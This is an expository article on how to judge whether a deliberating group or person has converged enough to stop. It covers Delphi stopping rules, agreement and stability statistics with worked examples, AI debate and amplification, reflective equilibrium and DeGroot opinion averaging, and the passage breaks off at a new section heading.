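# When to stop deliberating: how to tell that a group or a person has converged enough to act

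## What it means for a deliberation to converge

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons before a decision, whether by one person or by a group such as a jury, an expert panel or a citizens' assembly. A stopping rule is a condition that ends a deliberation once it is met, such as a number of meetings, a level of agreement or a deadline. People often defend such a rule by saying that the deliberation has converged, meaning roughly that more of it would not change the result. But "converged" can refer to several different conditions, and a group can meet one of them without meeting the others.

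In 2024, 38 addiction experts, including clinicians and people who had lived with addiction, worked out advice for American hospitals on what to do when a patient uses drugs on the ward. Donroe, Calcaterra and colleagues (2025), who describe the process in *Recommendations for Addressing In-Hospital Substance Use From a National Delphi Consensus Process*, set two rules before the first vote. A recommendation would pass at 80% agreement, and voting would end after three rounds, each a cycle of answering, receiving feedback and having the chance to revise. One item proposed that the floor nursing staff should be involved in the response. In the first round 21 of 38 panellists answered "always" (55%), in the second 26 of 34 (76%), and in the third 28 of 35 (exactly 80%). The item went into the published list, but one vote fewer would have kept it out. A hospital considering the item for its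 own policy would want to know whether the panel had really finished deliberating.

### Four properties, and being right

Agreement is how similar the participants' answers are at one moment. The panel ended with 80% agreement, though that figure depends on which answers count as the same. If "always" and "sometimes" are counted together, as the study's rule for a "sometimes" recommendation allowed, 30 of 34 panellists already agreed in round two that nurses should be involved at least some of the time. The panel agreed on "always" one round later.

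Stability is how little the answers change from one round to the next, whether or not people agree. On the nursing item, the share answering "always" rose by 21 percentage points between the first two rounds and by less than 4 between the last two, so the answers were becoming more stable.

Some studies measure both agreement and stability, and fairly often find one without the other. Ekkunagul, MacLeod and colleagues (2025), in *Peri‐operative pain management in major lower extremity amputation in vascular Surgery*, asked 72 British surgeons and anaesthetists about pain relief for leg amputations. They counted 75% on one side as strong consensus and a change of under 10 percentage points between rounds as stable. On fast-acting opioids as a rescue measure, 90% of those answering agreed, but agreement had risen 17.4 points since the previous round, too much to count as stable. On whether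 ultrasound guidance makes nerve catheters more reliable, 29% agreed, 31% disagreed and the rest were in the middle, and these answers had barely changed between rounds. Of the 42 statements that could be judged on both measures, 29 had agreement and stability, 11 had only stability and 2 had only agreement.

It matters whether a stopping rule tests for stable answers, agreement, or both. *American Society of Anesthesiologists Guidance on Periprocedural Fasting* kept each recommendation in the voting until a statistical test showed that answers were stable, and assessed agreement separately, with a threshold of 70%. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* required 80% agreement and, from the second round on, stable answers as well, with a limit of three rounds to avoid tiring the experts.

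A fixed point is a state that the next step of the process would leave unchanged. Stability rules compare only the last two rounds, so a group can pass them without having reached a fixed point. A drift of 3 points a round passes most stability rules but adds up to 15 points over five rounds. A group can also reach a fixed point through a large change, as the surgeons and anaesthetists who moved 17 points on rescue opioids may have done. Nobody ran another round on that item or the nursing item, so it is unknown whether either had reached a fixed point.

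A process is independent of its starting point if it ends in the same place wherever it began. The nursing item looks weakest on this property. In round three, 22 of 23 clinicians answered "always", but only 6 of the 12 people with experience of addiction did. If each group had kept its rate on a panel split evenly between them, "always" would have reached about 73% and missed the threshold. This estimate is rough because twelve people is a small group, a differently mixed panel would also have received different feedback, and the grouping must have shifted a little, since the clinicians' count rose from 21 to 23 after round one although the panel shrank. Still, the result seems to depend partly on who was invited.

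In what follows, x is the whole set of answers after a given round, and F(x) is the set after the next round. Agreement means that the answers within x are close to one another. Stability means that x is close to the previous round's answers. A fixed point is an x that another round would leave unchanged, so that F(x) = x. Independence means that repeated rounds lead to the same x from every starting set of answers.

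Suppose that in each round every panellist moves halfway towards the group's average. The gaps between them halve each time, so after ten rounds they are about a thousandth of their original size. The panel is then in near-perfect agreement, stable, and practically at a fixed point. But the rounds have only hidden the original spread. The average never changes, so a panel whose opening estimates average 40 ends at 40.

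Conversely, a process can be independent of its starting point but still far from stable. If each round replaces an estimate with half of itself plus 5, every estimate approaches 10, wherever it began, but an estimate of 1,000 is still at 505 after one round. A process can also have a fixed point and be independent of its start without producing agreement. If reflection leads clinicians to one view and patients to another, whatever either group said first, the two groups will never agree.

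A group can converge on a wrong answer. Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where the Delphi method began, tested the accuracy of group answers by asking students almanac questions whose answers he knew and they did not. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), he found that rounds of anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not, whereas face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. He also found that groups whose answers lay close together tended to have smaller errors, so agreement on factual questions is some evidence of truth, though far from proof. In one group that went through three rounds with feedback, the final answer was more accurate than the first on 10 of 20 questions, equally accurate on 4, and less accurate on 6.

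### Five ways of deliberating

The Delphi method surveys a panel of experts in several anonymous rounds and gives them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panellists never meet, which is meant to stop rank and loud voices from swaying the answers. The summary usually gives an average and a measure of spread, sometimes with the panellists' written reasons, and the final result is a statistic for the whole group. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025), most organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, commonly at two or three, and report whatever agreement they find. Others continue until the answers meet a set criterion.

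A deliberative poll gives a random sample of the public the same questionnaire before and after they study and discuss an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the format in 1988. In the first poll, held in Manchester in 1994, 301 people discussed crime for two days, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009). Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls and presents the shifts in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed. In a 2011 South Korean poll, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. Each poll ends on a schedule and measures opinion only twice, so the results show how much opinion changed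 but not whether it had stopped changing.

In AI safety, debate is a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge with less knowledge or time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The systems take turns making short statements up to a limit, a human picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge may feel sure at every step and be wrong at most of them. So in their account the debate continues after the judge feels able to decide, and ends when one side resigns because it expects no further statement to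 change the judge's mind.

When debaters argue before a judge, they never have to agree with each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this set-up from "debates" in which several models talk in turn and then take a majority vote, which is closer to a Delphi panel. Finishing a debate also doesn't guarantee a good verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to only 57.6%.

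Amplification is a method for training an AI model to imitate the answers a person gives to hard questions with the model's help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a loop in which the person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the person starts again with the improved model. At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Training uses no outside score for what counts as a good answer, so the target changes as the model improves. The process would naturally settle at a fixed point, where the model already answers as the person would with its help. The imagined limit of the loop is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In practice, a developer may well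 run out of money for training before reaching a fixed point.

One person can reach reflective equilibrium alone. It is a state in which a person's judgments and principles fit each other after mutual adjustment, and the philosopher John Rawls made the search for it the standard method of moral philosophy. Someone who believes that only consequences matter, and also that a doctor must not kill one patient to save five, has to qualify the principle or change their mind about the doctor. They then check whether the change creates new conflicts, and the search pauses when none remain. In the narrow version, the person mostly makes their existing judgments consistent. In the wide version, they also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics.

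### Two senses of "reflective equilibrium"

Writers use "reflective equilibrium" in two senses. Many philosophers mean a temporary fit among the judgments and principles a person holds now. Others, including many who discuss what advanced AI should value, mean the final views a person would hold after hearing every relevant argument. Readers who assume one sense can badly misread an author who intends the other.

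At least on a limited topic, a person can reach a temporary fit among their beliefs, and check it, by setting out what they accept and looking for conflicts. This fit is a kind of agreement, but between one person's beliefs rather than between people. A new argument may later upset it.

The final state can't be checked this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, an argument against one principle tends to suggest new variants of it, which invite new arguments, and Rawls doubted that anyone could get through them all. A person can only estimate where their deliberation would end, perhaps from how rarely new arguments still change their mind. Talk of *the* final equilibrium also assumes that the starting point doesn't affect the result, which nobody has shown for moral reflection. Rawls allowed that even one person might have more than one equilibrium,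 and that the course of their reflection could affect which principles they settled on. Reading the same arguments in a different order might lead them to a different morality that was also stable. There may also be no final state, if some people would keep circling among the same few positions as old arguments came up again.

### Why values are harder than forecasts

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave eight groups of about 20 people each a two-round Delphi on 40 questions about the near future, and found the method at least as effective there as on almanac facts. An organiser with enough scored forecasts from Delphis that ran to a third round can compare the second-round answers with the third-round ones to learn whether the extra round was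 worth having, which gives the stopping rule a track record.

Later events rarely show whether a group answered a value question well. They can't show, for example, that a panel should have given patients' privacy more weight, or that it would have done so in a fourth round. Dalkey recognized this problem in 1969 and proposed three indirect tests. If a group is estimating something real, its members' answers should form a sensible distribution rather than scatter haphazardly, the answers should move closer together when members see feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar judgments.

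In *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, Dalkey and Rourke (1971) had two groups of students list and rate what matters in higher education and in the quality of life. The ratings mostly clustered around a single peak, correlated highly between the groups, and converged about as much as answers to factual questions do. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits values as well as facts. That seems too quick, because both groups were students at the same university, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people with very different lives would have concluded. Shared assumptions would produce all three results as easily as shared insight. Dalkey had also noted some evidence that people hardly converge at all when they state their personal feelings about a question.

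A hospital could study the factual part of the nursing item, for instance by checking whether more patients walk out before their treatment is finished when nurses are always brought in. But across the whole list, Donroe and colleagues found that clinicians were more concerned with safety and with what a hospital can manage, while people with experience of addiction were more wary of anything that limited patients' own decisions. A count of early departures would inform both groups, but they would still have to judge how much a patient's freedom to decide should weigh against a nurse's safety.

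## Setting and testing a stopping rule for an expert panel

A panel that is split over values may never agree, so its organiser needs a rule that can end the voting without agreement. Delphi organisers mostly stop after a set number of rounds, when enough panellists agree, or when the answers have stopped changing. The same votes can satisfy one of these rules but not another.

### The three rules

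If the organiser fixes the number of rounds in advance, panellists know how much time they are committing, and nobody can prolong the study until a favoured answer wins. But the answers may still be shifting when the last round closes. MacFarlane and Zierhut found no empirical rationale for the usual choice of two or three rounds, and they cite a review of 126 Delphi studies in which only 18 reported strong consensus after the third round.

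An agreement threshold ends the voting once a set share of the panel gives the same answer. In *Development of the long COVID*, which describes a new quality-of-life scale, the researchers set the threshold at 75% and stopped after round two, when the panel had reached it. If agreement rises and falls between rounds, this rule tends to stop the voting after a rise, because that is when agreement reaches the threshold. If the panel stays split, the voting never ends unless the organiser also sets a maximum number of rounds.

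In a 1979 paper on when to end Delphi studies, Dajani, Sincoff and Talley argued that organisers should test whether answers are stable before assessing agreement. While answers are still changing, 80% agreement in one round could become 65% in the next. Once answers have settled, the organiser can see whether the panel has reached near-unanimity, a bare majority or an even split. On this view, a stable split is as much a result as a consensus, because it shows that people who know the subject still differ after seeing a summary of each other's answers.

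Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, also holds that consensus is not the aim of the Delphi technique, although measuring it is an important part of the analysis. He reviewed the literature since the 1960s and identified 15 types of measure for consensus, stability or both. He also found mistakes in researchers' statistical tests or in the assumptions behind them.

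In the British panel on amputation pain, Ekkunagul and colleagues closed ten statements after the second round because the panel had not agreed and its answers had barely changed. Further rounds might have produced a few more agreements, but the researchers instead published the divisions as open questions for research.

### What organisers do in practice

Few organisers follow Dajani's advice. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 287 studies published between 2018 and early 2021. In 30% the organisers stopped after a set number of rounds, in 23% when they had reached consensus, and in 9% when answers were stable. In 46% the reviewers could not tell why the study had ended. (Some studies used more than one rule, so the figures add up to more than 100%.) Just over half of the studies ran three rounds, about a third ran two,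 and the most any study ran was eight.

Some of the unclear studies may have used a sensible rule without reporting it. But the reviewers included only studies that stated how they defined consensus. They excluded 194 of the 490 they considered because it was unclear how consensus was determined or whether the study was a Delphi, so practice across all published Delphis is probably worse than these figures suggest.

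Only 36% of the 287 studies reported fixing their definition of consensus in advance. Another 3% set it afterwards, and the rest didn't say. This is a serious gap, because an organiser who chooses the definition after seeing the votes can get almost any result. MacFarlane and Zierhut describe a reanalysis in which researchers applied 25 published definitions of consensus to several finished Delphis. Depending on the definition, between 0% and 84% of the items reached consensus.

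Another reason so few studies test stability is that many organisers drop an item from the questionnaire as soon as the panel agrees on it, to keep the next round short. As Schifano and Niederberger point out, nobody can then check whether the agreement would have held. The stability of the items that go into the final recommendations is therefore often unknown.

### Measuring agreement

#### Percentage agreement

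In 81% of the studies, organisers defined consensus as percentage agreement. If k of the n people who answer an item give the same answer, then

percentage agreement = 100 × k / n.

The most common thresholds were 70%, 80% and 75%, in that order. Whether a panel reaches its threshold depends on which answers the organisers count together. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", most organisers add the top two points together, while some count only one. In 12% of the studies, it was unclear which points they had counted. The length of the scale matters too. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment with a 75% threshold in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least, partly because the definition of consensus covered a different number of points on each scale.

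The level of agreement can also change because the number of people answering changes. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) ran a small Delphi to see how consensus measures behave. Twelve students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy rated eight statements about teamwork over three rounds. On one statement, seven students agreed in every round, but two of the 12 missed round two, so agreement went from 58% to 70% and back to 58%. Both absentees disagreed with the statement when they returned. An organiser using a 70% threshold would have stopped at round two and recorded a consensus because two people hadn't replied.

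#### Interquartile range

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the answers. If Q1 is the value a quarter of the way up the ordered list of answers and Q3 the value three quarters of the way up, then

interquartile range = Q3 − Q1.

Shang (2023), in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, gives the usual cut-offs for the interquartile range as 1 or less on a four- or five-point scale and 2 or less on a ten-point scale. He prefers this range to the standard deviation because the points on a rating scale have an order but no fixed distance between them. But the interquartile range ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, so it can hide a sizeable minority. If 16 of 20 panellists answer 4 and the other four answer 1, the range is 0, the same as if everyone had answered 4.

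#### Kendall's W

When panellists rank items instead of rating them, organisers often use Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. Suppose m experts each rank n items. The organiser adds up the ranks each item received, takes each total's distance from the average total, squares these distances and sums them to get S. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W runs from 0, where the rankings have nothing in common, to 1, where they are identical. If three experts rank three items in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18 and W is 1. If one of them reverses the order, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, S is 2 and W falls to 0.11.

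Researchers often report W with a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the rankings were unrelated. A low p-value is evidence of some agreement, but not necessarily of strong agreement. With 30 experts and 20 items, a W of only 0.1 is highly significant. *Establishment and application of an infection prevention and control system for patients* reported values of W from 0.246 to 0.358 with p below 0.05, and described this as moderate consensus. On the scale in *Validating nonverbal cues for assessing physician empathy in telemedicine*, any W under 0.3 is weak.

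### Measuring stability

A group is stable if its totals hardly change between rounds, and an individual is stable if they give the same answer again. A group can be stable even when some of its members are not, because their changes of mind can cancel out.

#### Change in the group's totals

The simplest measure for a group is the change in its percentages or its average. Ekkunagul and colleagues set their 10-point limit on the change in percentages. For the average rating, MacFarlane and Zierhut suggest, as examples, a change of no more than 0.2 points or a quarter of a standard deviation.

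Even a plain margin like this can miss a real shift. One statement in the amputation study was that doctors should consider epidurals for pain relief on the ward before and after the operation. Between rounds, the share agreeing fell by 9.2 points to 36%, and the share disagreeing rose by 8.2 points to 47%. These changes imply that about 45% had agreed and 39% had disagreed in the earlier round, so the panel had gone from leaning in favour to leaning against. The statement still counted as stable because both changes were under 10 points.

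#### The chi-square test

Dajani and his co-authors proposed a chi-square test instead. The organiser draws up a table with a row for each round and a column for each answer, and works out how many answers each cell would hold if the round made no difference. With O for the observed count in a cell and E for the expected one, the statistic is the sum over all cells:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

A large value suggests that the distribution of answers changed between rounds. Holey and colleagues object that the test only checks whether the answers are independent of the round they came from, not whether panellists repeated their answers. They are right about individuals, but the test is more defensible as a check on the group's totals. Even then, it treats the two rows as answers from different people, when in a Delphi the same panel answers twice.

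#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test avoids that problem by pairing each person's two answers. It applies where there are only two possible answers, such as agree and disagree. If b people switch from agree to disagree and c switch from disagree to agree, then

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, explain how to use the McNemar test. The test assumes that equal numbers of panellists switch in each direction. If the statistic is below 3.841, the usual cut-off for p = 0.05, the organiser concludes that opinion has not significantly changed and drops the item. For small numbers, they also give a corrected version, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between the numbers switching each way before squaring.

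#### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is better known as a measure of how far two raters agree, but it can also compare one round with the next. It takes the share of panellists who gave the same answer twice and adjusts it for the share who would have done so by chance:

kappa = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share).

A kappa of 1 means everyone repeated their answer. A kappa of 0 means repeats were no more common than expected by chance, and a negative kappa means they were less common than that. On longer scales, researchers use a weighted version, which treats a move from 1 to 5 as a bigger change than a move from 1 to 2. For example, *Exploring the Potential of Emerging Technologies to Meet the Care and Support* used weighted kappa to check the stability of 37 items between two rounds.

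#### A panel that is stable only in total

Suppose 20 panellists vote on an item twice, and 16 agree each time. Between the rounds, four switch from agree to disagree and four switch the other way.

| | Agree in round 2 | Disagree in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree in round 1** | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **Disagree in round 1** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Percentage agreement is 80% in both rounds. McNemar's statistic is (4 − 4)² / 8 = 0, so the responses look perfectly stable by that test. The chi-square statistic for the two sets of totals is also 0.

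Kappa, by contrast, is negative. Twelve of the 20 people repeated their answer, a share of 0.60. The share expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 for agreeing twice plus 0.2 × 0.2 for disagreeing twice, or 0.68. So kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25. The other eight people changed sides, including all the original dissenters. An organiser who saw only the totals would not know that 40% of the panel had changed their minds, which leaves little reason to expect the same 80% next time.

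Kappa can also mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose that 19 of 20 people agree in each round and only one person switches each way. Then 18 of 20 (0.9) have repeated their answer, but the share expected by chance is 0.905, so kappa is −0.05, which is worse than chance even though almost nobody moved. In such cases, a simple count of the people who switched is more informative.

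#### Kappa in a real panel

Holey and colleagues calculated weighted kappa for each of their eight statements. Kappa measures how consistently each student ranked a statement's importance, while the first column of figures below shows how many students agreed with the statement.

| Statement | Agreed in round 3 (of 12) | Kappa, rounds 1–2 | Kappa, rounds 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.642 | 0.836 |
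| 2 | 11 | 0.697 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.498 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.696 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.627 | 0.641 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.313 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.515 | 0.690 |

By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement, those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement, and higher values almost perfect agreement. Holey and colleagues see a trend towards stability. Average kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.66, although kappa rose on five statements and fell on three. The trend is modest, given that the panel had 12 students and two of them missed the middle round. The researchers also reworded some statements between rounds, so the new wording may explain part of the change.

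By the third round, the students all agreed with Statement 4, although five of the 12 had disagreed with it at first. Their importance rankings for it had also become similar. But its kappa never reached 0.5, because individual students were still changing where they ranked it. Statement 7 had the lowest kappa in the table, 0.313, even though the group ranked it most important in every round. Holey and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of answers caused this, which is the same flaw as in the example of 19 out of 20.

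In their written comments on the four statements the group considered least important, students were still raising new themes in round three, in some cases while the numbers looked settled. Holey and colleagues would keep running rounds until no new themes appear. That seems a useful check, since a new argument is one of the few things that could still change a settled panel's views.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean stable

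Several research teams have tested for change and taken a p-value above 0.05 as proof of stability. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* and *Entrustment in physician-patient communication* used McNemar's test. *Identifying core competencies for practicing public health professionals* used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which similarly tests for change in ratings by comparing the sizes of the upward and downward changes.

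A high p-value only means that the data are compatible with no overall shift. In a small panel, they may be just as compatible with a large shift. For example, agreement in a panel of 12 might rise from six people (50%) in round two to ten (83%) in round three because four people switch to agreeing and nobody switches back. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. That is above 0.05, so the item counts as stable. It also passes an 80% threshold, so the organiser would close it as a consensus even though a third of the panel had just changed sides.

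For the exact p-value to fall below 0.05, at least six people would have to switch, all in the same direction, which is half of a 12-member panel. The result can also depend on the version of the test. With four one-way switches, McNemar's statistic is 4 without the correction, just over the cut-off for a significant change, but only 2.25 with it.

Kalaian and Kasim illustrate their methods with invented data that show the problem. In one example, 11 experts rate an item twice. Ten of them change their rating, six by two points or more, and the average rises from 2.73 to 3.55. A paired t-test, which compares the two averages, gives a p-value of 0.18. Kalaian and Kasim conclude that there was little change and that the organiser should remove the item. In another example, seven of eight experts change their rating, but the rises and falls nearly cancel out, and the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value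 of 0.93.

They recommend gathering evidence from as many methods as possible, but their own methods give conflicting results on the 11-expert item. One method is to correlate the experts' ratings in the two rounds and continue if the correlation is near zero, which means that the first ratings barely predict the second. The correlation here is about 0.04, so by this criterion the item needs another round.

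#### Studies with the opposite rule

Some researchers have taken a p-value *below* 0.05 as the sign of stability, and published tables of Delphi criteria in nursing and clinical research have listed it that way for a Wilcoxon test. MacFarlane and Zierhut summarise the stability criterion of a Canadian Delphi on genetic services as a "significant difference in scores between rounds", though they may only mean that the researchers tested for one. An organiser who applied this criterion literally would stop asking about the items whose scores had clearly changed and keep asking about the rest.

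The meaning of a p-value depends on what the test assumes, and the confusion probably arises because a low p-value is the desired result in other Delphi statistics. In *A Delphi method on the positive impact of COVID-19 on higher education*, the researchers tested Kendall's W against the assumption that the experts' rankings were inconsistent, so they wanted a p-value below 0.05 and would have run a third round without one. A low p-value is also desirable when testing the correlation between rounds. In Kalaian and Kasim's example with six experts, the correlation is fairly high, at 0.772, but not significant, so they advise keeping the item for another round.

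| Test | Starting assumption | What p below 0.05 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, answers by round | Answers are distributed alike in both rounds | The distribution changed |
| McNemar, Wilcoxon signed-rank | Changes in the two directions balance out | The group moved in one direction |
| Correlation between rounds | First and second ratings are unrelated | Panellists' ratings in one round are related to those in the next |
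| Kendall's W | The experts' rankings are unrelated | There is some agreement, perhaps only a little |

*Factors Influencing Consultant Knee Surgeons' Decision Making in Anterior Cruciate Ligament (ACL)* took a more careful approach. It compared only the answers of surgeons who had completed the rounds, so that dropouts would not be mistaken for changes of mind. It also reported the exact p-value as a measure of how compatible the answers were with no change, rather than treating 0.05 as a cutoff. Even so, a p-value doesn't measure how many people changed their answers or by how much.

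Shang doubts whether such tests measure stability at all. A significance test helps a researcher generalise from a random sample to a larger population, but Delphi panels are hand-picked. For most panels, it is simpler to count how many panellists changed their answer, which the organiser can do if they have kept each panellist's answers from both rounds.

### A rule to write down before the first round

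The following rule combines these elements for items that panellists can agree or disagree with. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards, and an organiser can change them only before the first vote.

1. **Threshold.** At least 80% of those who answer choose "agree" or "strongly agree", or at least 80% choose the two options on the other side. Shang considers 70% to 80% rigorous enough for most purposes, and suggests 90% or more for matters such as end-of-life guidelines. The organiser also states how abstentions count and what share of the panel has to answer.
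2. **Group stability.** Since the previous round, the share agreeing and the share disagreeing have each changed by less than 10 points, and the larger side is still the larger. The organiser compares only people who answered both times. In a panel of 12, each person is worth about 8 points, so this allows a net change of one person.
3. **Individual stability.** No more than one in five of those who answered both times have changed sides, counting a move to or from the middle of the scale as a change. On longer scales the organiser can report weighted kappa as well, but shouldn't rely on it where nearly everyone gave the same answer.
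4. **Rounds.** Each item goes to at least two rounds in the same wording, including items that pass the threshold the first time. The maximum is three rounds, which is also the limit that Schifano and Niederberger recommend. Voting on an item ends earlier if it is stable, whether or not the panel agrees.

The fourth point means the organiser has to settle the wording of every item by round two. Ekkunagul and colleagues introduced two new statements in their third and final round. One reached 94% agreement and the other 70%, but they had no way to test the stability of either.

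In the example of 20 panellists, the item meets the threshold and the group's totals are stable, but eight people changed sides and the rule allows only four. The item would go to another round if any rounds remained. In the panel of 12, agreement of 83% is high enough, but it rose by 33 percentage points, so this item would also stay open. Neither item would count as a consensus if voting ended there.

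The rule should also state in advance how the organiser will report each possible outcome.

| Threshold met? | Stable? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Consensus, with the full spread of answers |
| No | Yes | A stable split, with the size of each side and its reasons |
| Yes | No | Provisional agreement, with the size of the last change |
| No | No | Unresolved when the rounds ran out |

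A panel can pass all these tests even if its members simply gave in to the majority they saw in the feedback. The tests also don't show whether a fourth round would be worth running.

A stable split needs a fuller description than "no consensus". In the amputation study, 35 of the 55 people who answered (64%) agreed that patients should routinely start gabapentinoids, a class of drugs for nerve pain, before the operation. This was short of the 75% threshold, but 13 of the others chose the middle of the scale and only 7 disagreed. Better evidence might persuade the undecided. On epidurals, the panel had two sizeable camps, with 23 of 64 in favour and 30 against, and a hospital reading the results would want to know why each held its view.

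## Judging how far a slowing process still has to go

Stability tests measure how much a panel changed in the last round. An organiser deciding whether to run another round needs to know how much change is still to come, which could be almost any amount even if the last change was small. To estimate it from the last change, the organiser needs some reason to think that later changes will be smaller still, and an idea of how fast they shrink.

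### Steps that shrink by a fixed factor

In the simplest case, each step is at most q times as large as the one before, where q is a number below 1. If the last step was d, the next is at most qd, the one after that at most q²d, and so on. Adding them all up gives

distance left ≤ qd + q²d + q³d + … = d × q / (1 − q).

Suppose three panels each moved 2 percentage points in their last step, and each further step is at most q times the size of the one before. The remaining movement is then at most 2 points if q is 0.5, 8 if q is 0.8, and 38 if q is 0.95. A stability rule based only on the last step gives the same result for all three panels.

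Estimating q takes at least two steps, and so at least three sets of answers, so a two-round Delphi is too short. On the nursing item, the share answering "always" rose by 21.2 points and then by 3.5, a ratio of about 0.17. If every later step shrank at least that fast, less than 1 point would remain. But if one more panellist had answered "always" in the third round, the ratio would have been 0.30 and up to 2.8 points would remain. A single ratio from a small panel is therefore a weak basis for a forecast, and the next ratio may also be different.

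Steps can also shrink towards zero without the total ever levelling off. Suppose a committee raises its estimate of a project's cost by £10 million in the first round, £5 million in the second, and £10/n million in the nth. The tenth step is only £1 million, but the ten after it add another £6.7 million. The total grows without limit because the fractions 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the four from 1/5 to 1/8, the eight from 1/9 to 1/16, and each later group twice as long as the one before. The bound doesn't apply here because the ratio between successive steps approaches 1, so no q below 1 is at least as large as every ratio.

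### When people average each other's opinions

Whether a real group has a q below 1 depends on how its members respond to one another. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which everyone repeatedly takes a weighted average of the group's opinions. As Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, write it, person i's next opinion is

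xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t),

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Nobody's weights are negative, each person's weights add up to 1, and they stay the same from round to round. The group approaches consensus from every starting point exactly when, after enough rounds, any two members put some weight on the same person, whether directly or through others. Two subgroups that listen only to themselves fail this condition.

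Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are estimating what percentage of patients will leave a hospital before their treatment is finished, and weigh each other's estimates like this:

| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Ben** | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| **Cara** | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

They start at 20, 60 and 80. Cara's first revision is 0.06 × 20 + 0.42 × 60 + 0.52 × 80 = 68.

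| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara | Change in Cara's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 | |
| 1 | 22.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 61.9 | 61.9 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 33.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 | −1.2 |
| 20 | 37.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 | −0.4 |
| Limit | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | |

After two rounds, Cara's steps have a ratio of 0.3, so the formula gives a remaining distance of about 1.5 points, but she actually has 24.4 points to go. Ben and Cara listen to each other a lot, so the gap between them shrinks by 90% a round, while the gap between the pair and Ann shrinks by only 10%. Cara's early steps come mostly from closing the gap with Ben, and after that only the slower closing of the gap with Ann remains.

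In DeGroot's model, the gap that closes most slowly sets the long-run speed. Each step multiplies the size of that gap by the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, ignoring signs, which here is 0.9. An organiser couldn't see this rate in Cara's first two steps, but could see it immediately in the distance between Ann and the average of the other two, which falls from 50 to 45 to 40.5. So when a panel has known camps, such as clinicians and people who have lived with addiction, it helps to track the gap between them separately.

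The three also end up at 40, although their opening estimates average 53.3. The consensus is 60% Ann's opening estimate and 20% each of the others'. Ben and Cara each give Ann a weight of only 6%, but she gives the two of them just 4% between them, so they move toward her more than she moves toward them in every round. Ann has more influence because she changes her estimate less, whether or not she knows more. If she had started at 70, the consensus would have been 70. So a q below 1 along one path doesn't rule out the process settling at a different value from another start, and the same may be true of repeated amplification.

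*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) models this kind of averaging among people who start with independent, noisy signals of the true value. As the group grows, its opinions converge to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. In this model, how quickly the group approaches consensus is unrelated to whether it approaches the truth.

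#### People who dig in

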